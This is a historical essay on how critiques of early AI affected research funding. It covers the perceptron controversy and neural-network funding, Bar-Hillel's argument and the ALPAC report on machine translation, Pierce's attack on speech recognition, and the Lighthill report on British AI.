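A record from the time gives different figures. At a tribute in July 1971, which the Congressional Record printed, the head of Cornell's biology division, Richard O'Brien, said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants only a few years earlier. O'Brien said the money had "melted like summer snow" and blamed the Mansfield Amendment. Neither he nor Denicoff blamed Minsky and Papert. Their accounts of the sums could both be right if O'Brien was counting grants from several agencies for all of Rosenblatt's projects.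 The amendment may well have hurt, since it is hard to think of a direct military use for memory experiments on rats, but it came too late to explain difficulties that Denicoff dated to well before the book.

Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident on July 11, 1971, his 43rd birthday. He was the last leader of the original groups still trying to build large perceptrons, as Widrow and SRI had already left neural-network research.

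### Competing explanations

Minsky and Papert decided to work out the limits of perceptrons soon after Papert arrived at MIT in 1963. From about 1965 they spread their results through talks and preprints. They contributed their main theorems to a mathematics symposium in New York in April 1966, three years before their book *Perceptrons* appeared.

Minsky and Papert both later acknowledged that money was part of their motive. Minsky told Olazaran that neural-network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" although the work did not seem to be going anywhere. Papert wrote in 1988 that he and Minsky were driven partly by seeing funding and energy wasted on misleading applications. These admissions do not establish that the two men got what they wanted. Papert also mocked the standard account by retelling it as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one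 artificial.

Participants and historians disagree about how much the book mattered. Robert Hecht-Nielsen, an engineer who founded a neural-network company in the 1980s, believed the book and the lobbying around it destroyed the field. Jack Cowan, a theorist who worked on neural networks through both decades, thought the preprints had discouraged people before the book appeared. Widrow and Michael Arbib, another early theorist, believed funding and interest had already gone.

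Hecht-Nielsen's version fits the dates least well. By 1969 the Army's contract with SRI had been over for three years, and Widrow was working on antennas. By Denicoff's account, ARPA had never funded Rosenblatt, so it had little to take away, at least from him. DARPA's 1988 study of neural networks nevertheless repeated the popular story that the agency largely abandoned the field after Minsky and Papert pointed out the exclusive-or problem. The study is weaker confirmation than its official status suggests, because it was written almost twenty years later and directed by Widrow, who had left the field for different reasons.

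Cowan's version fits better, because Minsky had been arguing against perceptrons at conferences since the late 1950s. The early researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that many of the book's points had affected the field by the mid-1960s. Still, Widrow and Nilsson would have learned little about single-layer networks from a preprint that they didn't already know from their own machines. Widrow recalled that when he first saw the book, he thought its results were "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks his group had been studying. If the preprints hurt the field, it was probably by influencing people who were deciding whether to enter or fund it, and few of those people appear in the interviews.

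Minsky's account of how *Perceptrons* affected research changed after neural networks revived. In 1981 he told the writer Jeremy Bernstein that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book, and that "our book put a stop to those". In the 1988 edition, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts, he and Papert argued that work had already slowed considerably by 1969 for lack of new results. He could take credit for ending the research while neural networks looked dead, but after their revival it was more comfortable to say that they had already been failing. The 1988 account agrees better with the evidence from the 1960s.

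In a 2011 interview, *The problem with perceptrons*, Minsky called it a "false rumor" that a new training method had overcome the limits of perceptrons. In 1969, he and Papert had offered it as an intuitive judgment that networks of many layers shared these limits, but by 2011 he was treating this as established.

In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) focuses on how a book about single-layer machines came to count as proof against neural networks in general. Olazaran calls this reading the field's official history and argues that it arose because symbolic AI was establishing itself as the legitimate approach, with its own funding and authorities.

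Some of the evidence for this appears in publications from the period. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, the main collection of early AI papers, because they considered progress in the area "barely discernible". In 1976 Newell and Simon counted the absence of "specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for the symbolic approach, an argument that works only if neural networks do not count as a competitor.

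Olazaran's account is persuasive about the field's reputation, but it explains less well why the first groups broke up. He follows a school of sociology which holds that technical superiority cannot explain why one side wins a scientific dispute, because the dispute determines which side counts as superior. This approach rules out in advance the simpler explanation, given by several interviewees, that the machines did not work well and nobody knew how to improve them.

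### Survival outside AI

Neural-network research shrank in the 1970s but never stopped. It moved toward psychology and brain science, and it was stronger in Europe than in the United States. James Anderson in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and David Willshaw in Britain worked on associative memories, networks that can recall a whole pattern from part of it. Willshaw and Christoph von der Malsburg modeled how the connections between two sheets of nerve cells form an orderly map. Stephen Grossberg developed networks that learn without being given the right answers. Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari continued work in Japan.

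AI had little room for neural-network researchers. A major AI conference decided in 1973 not to accept papers on pattern recognition, the subject closest to neural networks. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* points out that the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s made no use of statistics or probability. Pattern recognition developed largely as a separate subject. Two former members of the SRI group, Richard Duda and Peter Hart, published an influential book on it in 1973.

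The funding for this work is poorly documented. Most of these researchers probably relied on university posts and ordinary grants in psychology, biology or engineering. This support would have protected them from arguments about machine intelligence, since a good model of human memory is useful to a psychologist even if it never leads to a thinking machine.

The sources of funding are clearer by the 1980s. In their 1986 paper on backpropagation, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams acknowledged funding from the Office of Naval Research and a private body, the System Development Foundation. The Navy office had also funded the perceptron, which had lacked this training method.

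### How the money came back

The revival started with small meetings. Hinton and Anderson brought together scattered researchers at La Jolla, California, in 1979. In 1981 a group formed at the University of California, San Diego, which became known as the Parallel Distributed Processing group and published two influential volumes in 1986. Some of its members, including Rumelhart, had come from symbolic research. They wanted models that could cope with errors and missing information as people do, which symbolic programs did badly.

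The field then grew very quickly. A conference in 1985 drew 60 people, and its successor in 1986 drew 160. Nobody at the 1986 meeting recognized Widrow until a speaker mentioned him and he raised his hand to identify himself. The first large international conference, in 1987, drew 1,500. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT counted people who had published papers and estimated that the field grew from 200 researchers to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. In their survey of 700 researchers in 1990, about a third had come from electrical engineering and a fifth from the physical sciences. Only about 5 percent had come from psychology and cognitive science, although those fields had done much to keep the work going.

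DARPA's large-scale support came after most of this growth. A study it began in October 1987 led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years. The agency approved $33 million over 28 months, or about $14 million a year instead of the proposed $49 million. Its deputy director for research admitted that even this was a gamble, because the theory was not good enough to show that large networks would succeed where small ones had struggled. One aim of the program was to compare neural networks with symbolic AI and other established methods on the same problems.

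By 1989 most of the main US science and defense agencies had neural-network programs. In both the decline and the revival, researchers seem to have responded to technical prospects at least as much as to funders. Widrow left the field because he was stuck, and the newcomers of 1986 arrived before DARPA had offered them any funding.

### Did the critique cost decades?

A network trained in 1989 is a good test of how much sooner neural networks could have become useful if Minsky and Papert had never written about perceptrons. Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories trained it to read handwritten zip codes. It had about 10,000 adjustable weights, not many more than Minos, and learned from about 7,300 images. Training took three days on a workstation roughly as fast as the fastest computers of the late 1960s.

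So hardware did not strictly rule out such a network in 1970. But the computers it needed cost millions of dollars, and researchers on Navy grants of $50,000 could not have used one for days at a time. SRI's group had no digital computer at all until June 1964. Researchers would also have had to collect and digitize thousands of examples, whereas SRI was testing its machine on 75 slides. A rich sponsor such as ARPA could have paid for all this, so its preference for symbolic AI may have slowed neural-network research.

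The missing training method mattered more. Backpropagation went largely unnoticed for twelve years after Werbos's thesis. In a livelier field, someone would probably have noticed it earlier or found it independently. This is the best argument that the field's low reputation delayed progress, perhaps by five to ten years for small systems such as digit readers. The critique caused only part of that delay, because the early groups' failures had also damaged the field's reputation.

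The critique very likely did not delay modern deep learning by decades, because deep learning depended on data and computing power that were not available until much later. The network that won over most computer-vision researchers in 2012 had about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs, which its makers could get only because of the internet. Training it took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. At three million operations a second, a good speed for the late 1960s, that would have taken more than 5,000 years. More money for perceptrons would hardly have changed this, since computers became cheaper mainly because of demand from outside neural-network research.

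### The verdict

The perceptron theorems were correct, but they probably account for little of the funding that the original groups lost. Widrow seems to have left the field by choice, SRI's contract ended while its machine was struggling, and Rosenblatt was short of funds before *Perceptrons* appeared. All three groups would probably have declined even without the book, though Minsky's earlier arguments may have made ARPA harder to persuade.

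The critique more plausibly affected who entered the field afterward. Rumelhart told Olazaran that he read *Perceptrons* at the same time as a collection of symbolic AI papers edited by Minsky. He taught courses on both books, then followed the symbolic one in his own research. He came back to neural networks about a decade later, after running into difficulties with symbolic models of how people organize knowledge. Nobody knows how many others made the same choice and never came back, and grant records would not show it.

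## The case against machine translation and speech recognition

Machine translation also lost most of its American funding in the 1960s, and had a famous critic who thought its goal was unreachable. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and logician, began studying machine translation at MIT in 1951, when almost nobody else was. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimated that annual worldwide spending had grown from about $10,000 in 1952 to $3 million in 1958. He thought much of this effort was misdirected, because many groups wanted fully automatic translation as good as the work of an average qualified translator. Funders cut back after a government committee reported in 1966, but its reasons were mostly different from Bar-Hillel's.

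### The box in the pen

Warren Weaver, one of the Rockefeller Foundation officers who had doubted the Dartmouth proposal, was more hopeful about translation. In a 1949 memorandum that started much of the research, he suggested that a machine could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word from enough of the words around it.

Bar-Hillel gave a counterexample in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to his 1960 survey. In a short story, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it, and then comes the sentence "The box was in the pen." A machine has to decide whether "pen" means a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers immediately choose the enclosure because they know a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. The story doesn't mention the size of anything, so reading more of it doesn't help a machine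 that lacks this knowledge.

Noting which words tend to occur together doesn't solve the problem either. A program might take "pen" to mean the writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby. That works for "The pen was in the inkstand" but fails for "The inkstand was in the pen", which contains the same words.

Colleagues replied that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical" because people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might make the same inferences, but said nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to do so in the right circumstances.

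Bar-Hillel's example is convincing evidence that good translation requires knowledge of the world. His conclusion that machines will never translate well also depends on the premise that no machine can hold enough of that knowledge. He supported this premise only by pointing out how hard it would be to supply a machine with the knowledge.

He also wavered about how much he had proved. In the survey he called his argument an almost complete demonstration that the goal was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether", but in the appendix he mostly limited the claim to the foreseeable future. His doubts were about machines that could not learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word", and this exception for learning machines turned out to matter. In an earlier version of the argument, Bar-Hillel (1959) encouraged basic research on machines that would learn to translate.

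His practical advice was to let machines do part of the work and have people edit the result. He warned that partial success could mislead researchers. A program might cut the possible translations of a 20-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about 80, which looks like near success, but the four hard words would still have three possible translations each.

At the Cambridge Language Research Unit, Masterman (1959) replied that "reasonably idiomatic" translation, a more modest goal, was feasible. For *Human Translateability Test* (1959), F. H. Ellis of the same unit read the pen sentences to eight people without the story and found that people could be confused too; one listener asked whether "pen" meant a penitentiary. This finding doesn't count against Bar-Hillel, who claimed only that readers understand the sentence in context.

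### A committee counts the cost

In 1963 the director of the NSF, also acting for the Defense Department and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences to advise on the language research all three agencies funded. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members, Anthony Oettinger and David Hays, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) was a commissioned review, like the Lighthill report seven years later, so it went directly to the funders.

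The committee mainly asked whether the government needed machine translation, and decided that it didn't. There was no shortage of translators. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency, had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

Machine translation wasn't clearly cheaper or faster than human translation. An Air Force service in which people corrected a computer's output cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words and took 109 days on average. Outside contractors cost the Air Force $33, and the Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per 1,000 English words and guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

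Uncorrected machine translations were hard to read. In a test on physics texts, people read them 21 percent more slowly than a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. The translations were perhaps still good enough for a scientist who only wanted to know whether a paper was worth translating properly.

The government was spending about $13 million a year on translation and had spent about $20 million over a decade trying to automate it. John Hutchins, a historian of the field, thinks the true figure for American research was closer to $12 million or $13 million. In *ALPAC* (1996), he points out that much of the Air Force's share probably went to computer equipment.

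None of this is an in-principle critique. ALPAC considered a sudden breakthrough very unlikely but did not rule it out. It quoted Victor Yngve, Bar-Hillel's successor at MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible.

The committee recommended practical work on making translation faster and cheaper, and wanted the government to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science. Some people at the Academy feared that the report would end support for computational linguistics too, so Pierce added an estimate that the field needed $2.5 million to $3 million a year, spread over four or five centers. This was more than the roughly $2 million a year that the government had been spending on machine translation.

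### What happened to the money

Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had translation projects. Hutchins writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years. But the projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had stopped in 1962, Georgetown University received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. ALPAC therefore seems to have hastened a decline that had already begun and then kept new projects from starting. Hutchins lists projects, not yearly totals, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

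Readers remembered the rejection better than the recommendations. Even Hutchins's list of the final recommendations omits computational linguistics, which the committee put first.

Bar-Hillel's argument probably had little direct effect on funding. He wrote an early version of his survey, *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States* (1959), for one funder, the Office of Naval Research. Yet according to ALPAC's figures, the Navy then tripled its support, from $50,000 in fiscal 1961 to $150,000 in 1964. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, but was above $2 million in 1964. Some of this money may have paid for the partly automated systems that Bar-Hillel favored, but the funders had clearly not given up on machine translation.

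Bar-Hillel's influence on the committee is harder to establish. He did not appear before it, and his name is not in the main text of its report. However, the committee discussed "fully automatic high-quality machine translation", almost exactly his phrase, and it preferred machine aids for human translators, as he did. It also quoted Yngve's remark that the field had reached a "semantic barrier". Oettinger had helped Bar-Hillel with his survey, but Bar-Hillel wrote that Oettinger's group at Harvard already shared his view of partial automation.

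In *Machine Translation over Fifty Years*, Hutchins judges that Bar-Hillel's argument "carried much weight at the time". It probably made experts more willing to accept a negative report, but the committee's case about cost and demand didn't depend on Bar-Hillel's argument.

### Pierce against speech recognition

Pierce turned to speech in 1969 with a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" He compared the field's attraction for funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He also made an argument much like Bar-Hillel's. According to Furui (2015), *Whither Speech Recognition?*, Pierce argued that native speakers on a noisy train can follow a conversation that fluent foreigners cannot, because native speakers constantly guess at what they don't hear. Pierce concluded that general speech recognition was impossible without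 intelligence and knowledge of the language comparable to a native speaker's. He complained that the researchers were not doing proper experiments.

Pierce had authority over research at Bell Labs, so he could affect its work without persuading an outside funder. According to Furui, Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research for several years, until a researcher sent by the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it.

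ARPA did the opposite. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, the head of its computing office, committed $3 million a year for five years to a speech-understanding program, and he intended to follow it with another five years. The initial commitment was three-quarters of what the government had spent on machine translation, in half the time.

Pierce did not convince Roberts, the official whose decision mattered. The National Research Council writes that Roberts went against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Pierce, which Roberts recalled as saying that computers could not be made to understand speech. The committee was presumably ALPAC, but ALPAC's subject was translation, so Roberts may have been confusing its report with Pierce's letter.

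Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, a limited number of speakers and a quiet room. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the goals. According to KubeDojo's online history *The DARPA SUR Program*, HARPY misinterpreted about 5 percent of what people said, against a target of less than 10 percent, but took about 80 times as long to process speech as the speech itself lasted.

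The agency ended the program instead of funding its second five years, mainly because people disagreed about whether it had succeeded. Nobody had settled all the details of the tests at the start, and some of the agency's managers thought the systems had missed their goals. Licklider later said that the project had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device".

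In *Emerging trends*, Church (2017) blames Pierce's two critiques for a funding winter in speech and language that lasted until the mid-1980s. This explanation fits translation better than speech, because ARPA started its speech program after Pierce's letter and ended it for other reasons. But Pierce's complaint about poor experiments may have had a useful effect. When the agency returned to speech on a large scale in 1984, its managers and researchers agreed in advance on how to measure progress. Church credits this emphasis on evaluation to the program manager Charles Wayne, and argues that no other kind of program could have won funding in America at the time.

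### Learning instead of writing rules

Work on the approach that eventually succeeded continued after the program ended. Two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker, had built a speech recognizer that used statistics and no grammar rules. In 1975 they joined IBM, which was funding similar work with its own money. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), Frederick Jelinek, who led the IBM group, recalled that only four of its members originally knew anything about speech.

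A statistical recognizer multiplies two probabilities for each sentence the speaker might have said. One is the probability that someone would say that sentence, estimated from a large collection of text. The other is the probability that the sentence would produce the recorded sounds. "Ice cream" and "I scream" sound alike, but "ice cream" is far more probable after "a bowl of", so the program chooses it. This mechanizes the guessing that Pierce had described in his example of the noisy train.

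IBM began applying the same method to translation in 1988, as Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, recounts. It used the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence F, the program looks for the English sentence E with the highest value of

P(E) × P(F | E),

where P(E) is the probability of the English sentence and P(F | E) is the probability of the French sentence given the English one. The program estimates both from examples.

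In *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*, Hutchins notes that statistical translation had disappeared for almost thirty years before IBM's project. Bar-Hillel had warned researchers against overestimating statistics, and ALPAC had expected progress to come from linguistics. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) dates the wider shift toward statistical methods in computational linguistics to 1988.

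The early statistical systems used only a few neighboring words as context, so they would often have failed on sentences like Bar-Hillel's. Current language models process whole documents and are trained on a large part of the text on the internet. Their success with his famous example, the box in the pen, is weak evidence by itself because their training text probably included discussions of it, but they also routinely resolve similar ambiguities in new text. Between widely used languages, they now translate most ordinary documents about as well as a qualified translator, with no human editing.

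Bar-Hillel and Pierce were therefore right that translation and speech recognition depend on context and knowledge of the world, a point Dreyfus also made against symbolic AI. But Bar-Hillel was wrong to dismiss the universal encyclopedia. A network trained to predict text learns a great deal of such knowledge from the text itself, so nobody had to write down the sizes of boxes and playpens.

Bar-Hillel warned that a program choosing the most probable translation would make its mistakes in smooth, grammatical sentences, so readers would not notice them. Current systems do sometimes make such mistakes, especially in languages with little written text, which is a good reason to have a person check a translated contract or medical instruction.

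### The verdict

Bar-Hillel had a strong argument against machines that rely on handwritten knowledge, but it did not justify his conclusion that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible altogether. ALPAC's argument about cost and demand, not Bar-Hillel's, changed funding. It was largely right about the systems of 1966, although Hutchins fairly criticizes the committee for considering only the needs of American scientists and government agencies. Pierce's letter helped stop work at one laboratory for a few years but did not prevent a large ARPA program.

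Without ALPAC, American researchers would probably have built more systems for rough translation in the 1970s, as researchers in Europe and Japan continued to do, but they would probably not have reached today's quality much sooner. Even in the late 1970s, IBM's statistical recognizer needed about an hour of computing to decode one spoken sentence, and there was far too little digital text to learn from.

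## The Lighthill report and British AI

James Lighthill, like ALPAC, wrote for research funders. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of British university science, asked him for his opinion of AI. He had never worked in the field and spent two months on the assessment. He concluded that the useful parts of AI belonged to other subjects and that the work meant to connect them was failing. British support for basic AI research then shrank for about a decade.

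The Lighthill report makes one argument resembling an in-principle critique, about the explosive growth in the number of possibilities a program has to search. The argument is sound for programs that search blindly but much weaker for those that use cleverer methods. It probably had less effect on funding than the state of Britain's most important AI laboratory and Lighthill's views on the purpose of science.

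### Trouble at Edinburgh

Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who had become a reader in surgical science, started that laboratory in 1963 as a small research group in an Edinburgh flat. He then persuaded two Cambridge scientists to join him: Richard Gregory, a psychologist who studied perception, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had become interested in how the brain stores memories. A large SRC grant helped pay for their department. By 1973 its robot, FREDDY II, could assemble objects from a heap of parts.

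The founders disagreed about the purpose of the work. According to Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, Michie wanted design principles for intelligent robots, while the other two wanted to use programs to understand the mind. In *Brain boxes* (2025), the Royal Society archivist Jon Bushell describes more ordinary quarrels over administrative work, after Gregory left for Bristol in 1970, and over computer time. The university made each research group a separate department under a steering committee, but the tension continued.

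Sources give several reasons why the SRC wanted a review. Howe, who took over Gregory's group and saw the quarrel firsthand, says the council invited Lighthill because it had heard about the discord. Bushell emphasizes promised results that had not arrived and the cost of the American computers that both Edinburgh and Sussex, the other main center, wanted to buy. Lighthill wrote only that the council was receiving more and more applications from several disciplines and needed a general view of the field. These reasons are compatible.

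Haigh makes a stronger claim in Communications of the ACM, that the SRC commissioned the report "with the specific intent of justifying the withdrawal of funding" for Michie's laboratory. Haigh cites a study by the historian Jon Agar, who worked from Lighthill's own papers, but Agar's evidence supports a weaker claim. According to Bushell's summary of Agar's work, Lighthill received "quite a strong steer" about the expected findings. That casts doubt on the report's independence, which was the SRC's stated reason for choosing someone from outside the field. But the steer alone doesn't establish that the council had already decided to defund Michie and wanted a pretext.

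The published report can't settle the matter, because Lighthill removed all his specific comments on British research before it came out. The council may have learned much more about his opinion of Edinburgh than the public did.

### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972. The SRC published it early in 1973 with comments from four other scientists, two of whom strongly disagreed with him. The *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, therefore also contains much of the case against him.

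Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered attempts to replace people with machines for specific purposes, such as reading handwriting, translating documents, proving theorems or working out chemical structures. Category C covered using computers to study the brain and nervous system, including psychological models of memory, vision and language. He thought both had made respectable progress, although less than their researchers had hoped.

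Category B was the "bridge" between the other two, which Lighthill identified with building robots. He used "robot" to mean any device that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job, so the category included programs that played chess or moved imaginary blocks around a table. The boundaries confused even experts. Michie complained that computer chess was in B while a robot that packed parcels was in A, and McCarthy, in his review of the report, thought that chess was in A.

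Lighthill's argument depended largely on his classification. He assessed A as engineering and C as biology, and both already belonged to fields outside AI. A separate field of AI made sense only if B connected them, and he saw little value in B beyond its contributions to the other two. He found B the most disappointing of the three. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs at an English county club. Robots needed large amounts of computer time to distinguish everyday objects with very different shapes, even against a plain background.

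In his report to a funding council, Lighthill also speculated that men might build robots to compensate for being unable to give birth. He suggested that this could explain why so many robots played games and stacked bricks, but called the hypothesis highly uncertain.

### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill thought many of the disappointments had one general cause, researchers' failure to recognize the implications of the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its items grows much faster. The Sussex psychologist Stuart Sutherland, one of the four commentators, restated this in terms of search: if a program has n alternatives at every step and must look r steps ahead, there are n^r paths.

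With 10 choices at each of 10 steps, there are 10¹⁰ paths, or 10 billion. A computer checking a million paths a second would finish in just under three hours. With 20 steps there are 10²⁰ paths, and the same computer would need about 3 million years. A computer ten times as fast could look only one step further in the same time. Lighthill wrote that this combinatorial explosion had rapidly canceled out the advantages of more computer power in theorem proving, and he was right about programs that try every path.

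Researchers usually gave the program heuristics so that it could ignore most of the paths. Lighthill objected that the heuristics came from people, so a chess program's success mainly measured the skill of whoever had told it how to evaluate a position. "The intelligence contribution is human", he wrote. He also objected that heuristics seemed to work only in narrow areas where programmers had supplied a lot of detailed knowledge. His best example was DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments.

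Together these objections present AI researchers with a dilemma. A general program without detailed knowledge has to search blindly, which leads to a combinatorial explosion. Giving it enough knowledge to avoid the explosion makes it specialized, and means that people have done the thinking for it. The only way out would be a program that acquires its own knowledge across many subjects, but Lighthill thought that learning on this scale would also lead to a combinatorial explosion.

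Lighthill tested this against the work that had most impressed people. Terry Winograd's MIT thesis described a program that could hold a typed conversation about blocks on an imaginary table and move them on instruction. Lighthill admired it greatly, but he noted that a large computer could only just sustain a slow conversation about this tiny world. He predicted that any attempt to extend the methods to a much wider one would be "opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion". He was right about those methods, which nobody managed to extend to ordinary conversation.

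Lighthill's critique was only partly in principle. The arithmetic was, since no realistic budget could pay for a blind search 40 steps deep. He also remarked that the brain's ability to organize itself "may actually be unattainable through ingenious software developments". But his main conclusion was a forecast, which proved correct. He reported, with evident agreement, that students of the field thought it unrealistic to expect general systems with large stores of knowledge in the 20th century, and he refused to base any present decision on speculation about what might come later. Some of the scientists who wrote to him had suggested that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000.

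### What he thought science was for

Lighthill had a second reason to dislike category B, unrelated to search. He believed that research does best when tied closely to practical problems or to an established science with facts of its own. He expected automation to advance fastest where AI researchers learned the details of an industry and worked with its engineers, and he praised a new £40 million Japanese program to automate factory assembly. He expected computer models of the brain to succeed to the extent that their makers mastered psychology and neurobiology. He also thought that a country poorer than the United States could not afford to let its scientists avoid public disagreement in the hope of more money for everyone.

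This belief determined which work Lighthill favored far more than the combinatorial explosion did. He blamed the explosion for failures in category A as well as B, including theorem proving and speech recognition, yet he supported A. If the explosion had been his reason for rejecting B, he should have rejected much of A too.

The belief also led Lighthill to write favorably about an early form of the technology that eventually produced general-purpose AI, even though he was harshest about the people who were trying to produce such AI. He saw a real place for theorists who studied how neural networks might recall patterns, classify things and generalize, and he put this research in category C because it dealt with the brain. He listed David Willshaw, who worked on such networks, among the people whose writings or comments had helped him.

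Lighthill's view that useful problems make for better science is a claim about research policy, and the history of AI gives evidence for and against it. IBM's work on statistical speech recognition in the 1970s fits the view well. SRI's robot Shakey is evidence against it. Shakey clearly belonged to category B and never did a useful job, but Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael, who worked on it, devised a method for finding short routes that programmers still use in navigation and video games.

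### The replies

Sutherland objected first to the definition of B. He kept the letter but said it should stand for basic research, whose aim was to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behavior, whether or not they are economical or used by any animal. Lighthill had given no reason why this wasn't a proper scientific aim. McCarthy made the same complaint in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, writing that the three categories had no place for what should be the field's main activity, the study of information and problem solving in their own right. He pointed out that playing chess seems to require looking ahead, whether the player is made of neurons or transistors.

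Michie used an analogy from Lighthill's own field, fluid dynamics. He argued that building a robot is like building a wind tunnel, because both are equipment for testing a theory. The bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight is aerodynamics, not the wind tunnel. AI researchers were trying to develop the equivalent science, which Michie admitted was still primitive.

Sutherland and McCarthy both answered that the combinatorial explosion was nothing new. McCarthy wrote that AI researchers had known about it from the beginning, and that a heuristic, in the usual meaning of the word, is a device for reducing it. He conceded that some people had briefly expected too much from general heuristics in theorem proving. Sutherland thought it didn't matter scientifically that people supplied the heuristics, since learning how to express and combine them was one of the goals of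 the research. He called Lighthill's doubt about large stores of knowledge "almost an act of faith", because nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go. But he admitted that no solution was in sight for getting programs to create their own heuristics.

These replies answered Lighthill's logic well, but they were much less effective as a defense of British AI because the respondents disagreed with one another. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically accepted Lighthill's conclusions. He argued that AI had taken credit for programming techniques that originated elsewhere, and called its name "a rather pernicious label" for a mix of activities. But he did not want the whole field defunded. He thought treating AI as a bad thing would penalize sound attempts to make computers do complicated new jobs, while treating it as a good thing would waste money.

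Longuet-Higgins, whose department was under review, praised Lighthill's "shrewd and comprehensive critique" of AI's technological ambitions. He thought AI's main value was in helping to explain human thought, and suggested the name "cognitive science" for the subjects involved. He agreed with Lighthill about robots and technology, and Bushell describes him as firmly on Lighthill's side. But he also expressed sympathy for Sutherland's version of category B, and thought Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's hardware and too little to its software.

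Even Sutherland gave the council reasons to hesitate. He wrote that Britain had little first-class basic AI, that much of the work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and that spending a large sum such as £1 million immediately would not be profitable. Michie rejected this in a footnote, but said that as the founder of the longest-established British group he was the wrong person to rebut it, and referred readers to a favorable assessment by Nilsson.

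Michie objected most strongly to Lighthill's procedure. He wrote that Lighthill listed the leading American researchers as sources only because he had read their work, and that nobody had asked for their views, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. He added that if Lighthill meant his criticism of robots to apply to Edinburgh, he should have asked to see the robot while he was there.

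The argument continued in public in June 1973, when the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London. Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage, and Michie, Gregory and McCarthy opposed him. McCarthy told the audience that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" while trying to raise money for the Dartmouth workshop.

McCarthy wrote in his review of the report that "Lighthill had his shot at AI and missed", but he also criticized the field. He thought too many researchers got a computer to do something for the first time and published the fact without explaining how the program worked, which he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. He wished that inventors of general schemes for intelligence would express their hopes more cautiously, and he judged that AI had so far been only moderately successful.

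### How the explosion argument has fared

The combinatorial explosion is real. While Lighthill was writing, Stephen Cook and Richard Karp were publishing the founding results on NP-complete problems, which gave his worry a firmer basis than he had. But these results concern a problem's hardest cases, and a task that takes exponential time on every possible machine presumably takes a brain exponential time too. People play chess and hold conversations without examining every possibility, so there must be some way to do these things that avoids the explosion. A critic needs a further argument to show that machines can't use it, and Lighthill only suggested that it might depend on the brain's special hardware.

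The number of paths can also be a poor guide to the amount of work. In a town with 1,000 road junctions and four roads leading out of each, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, ways to drive 20 blocks from a given starting point. But many of these paths pass through the same junctions, so a program looking for the shortest route doesn't have to consider each path separately. It only has to record the best way found so far to each junction and deal with each junction once, which means looking at about 4,000 stretches of road.

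The method from the Shakey project improves on this by adding an estimate of the remaining distance, so that the program explores promising directions first. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that the program always finds a shortest route if the estimate is never too high. Needham mentioned their theorem as the sort of general principle that Lighthill doubted existed, although Needham didn't expect many more. Lighthill had written that a program like this depends on stored human estimates of how close each point is to the goal. On a road map, the program doesn't need them because it can calculate the straight-line distance from the coordinates.

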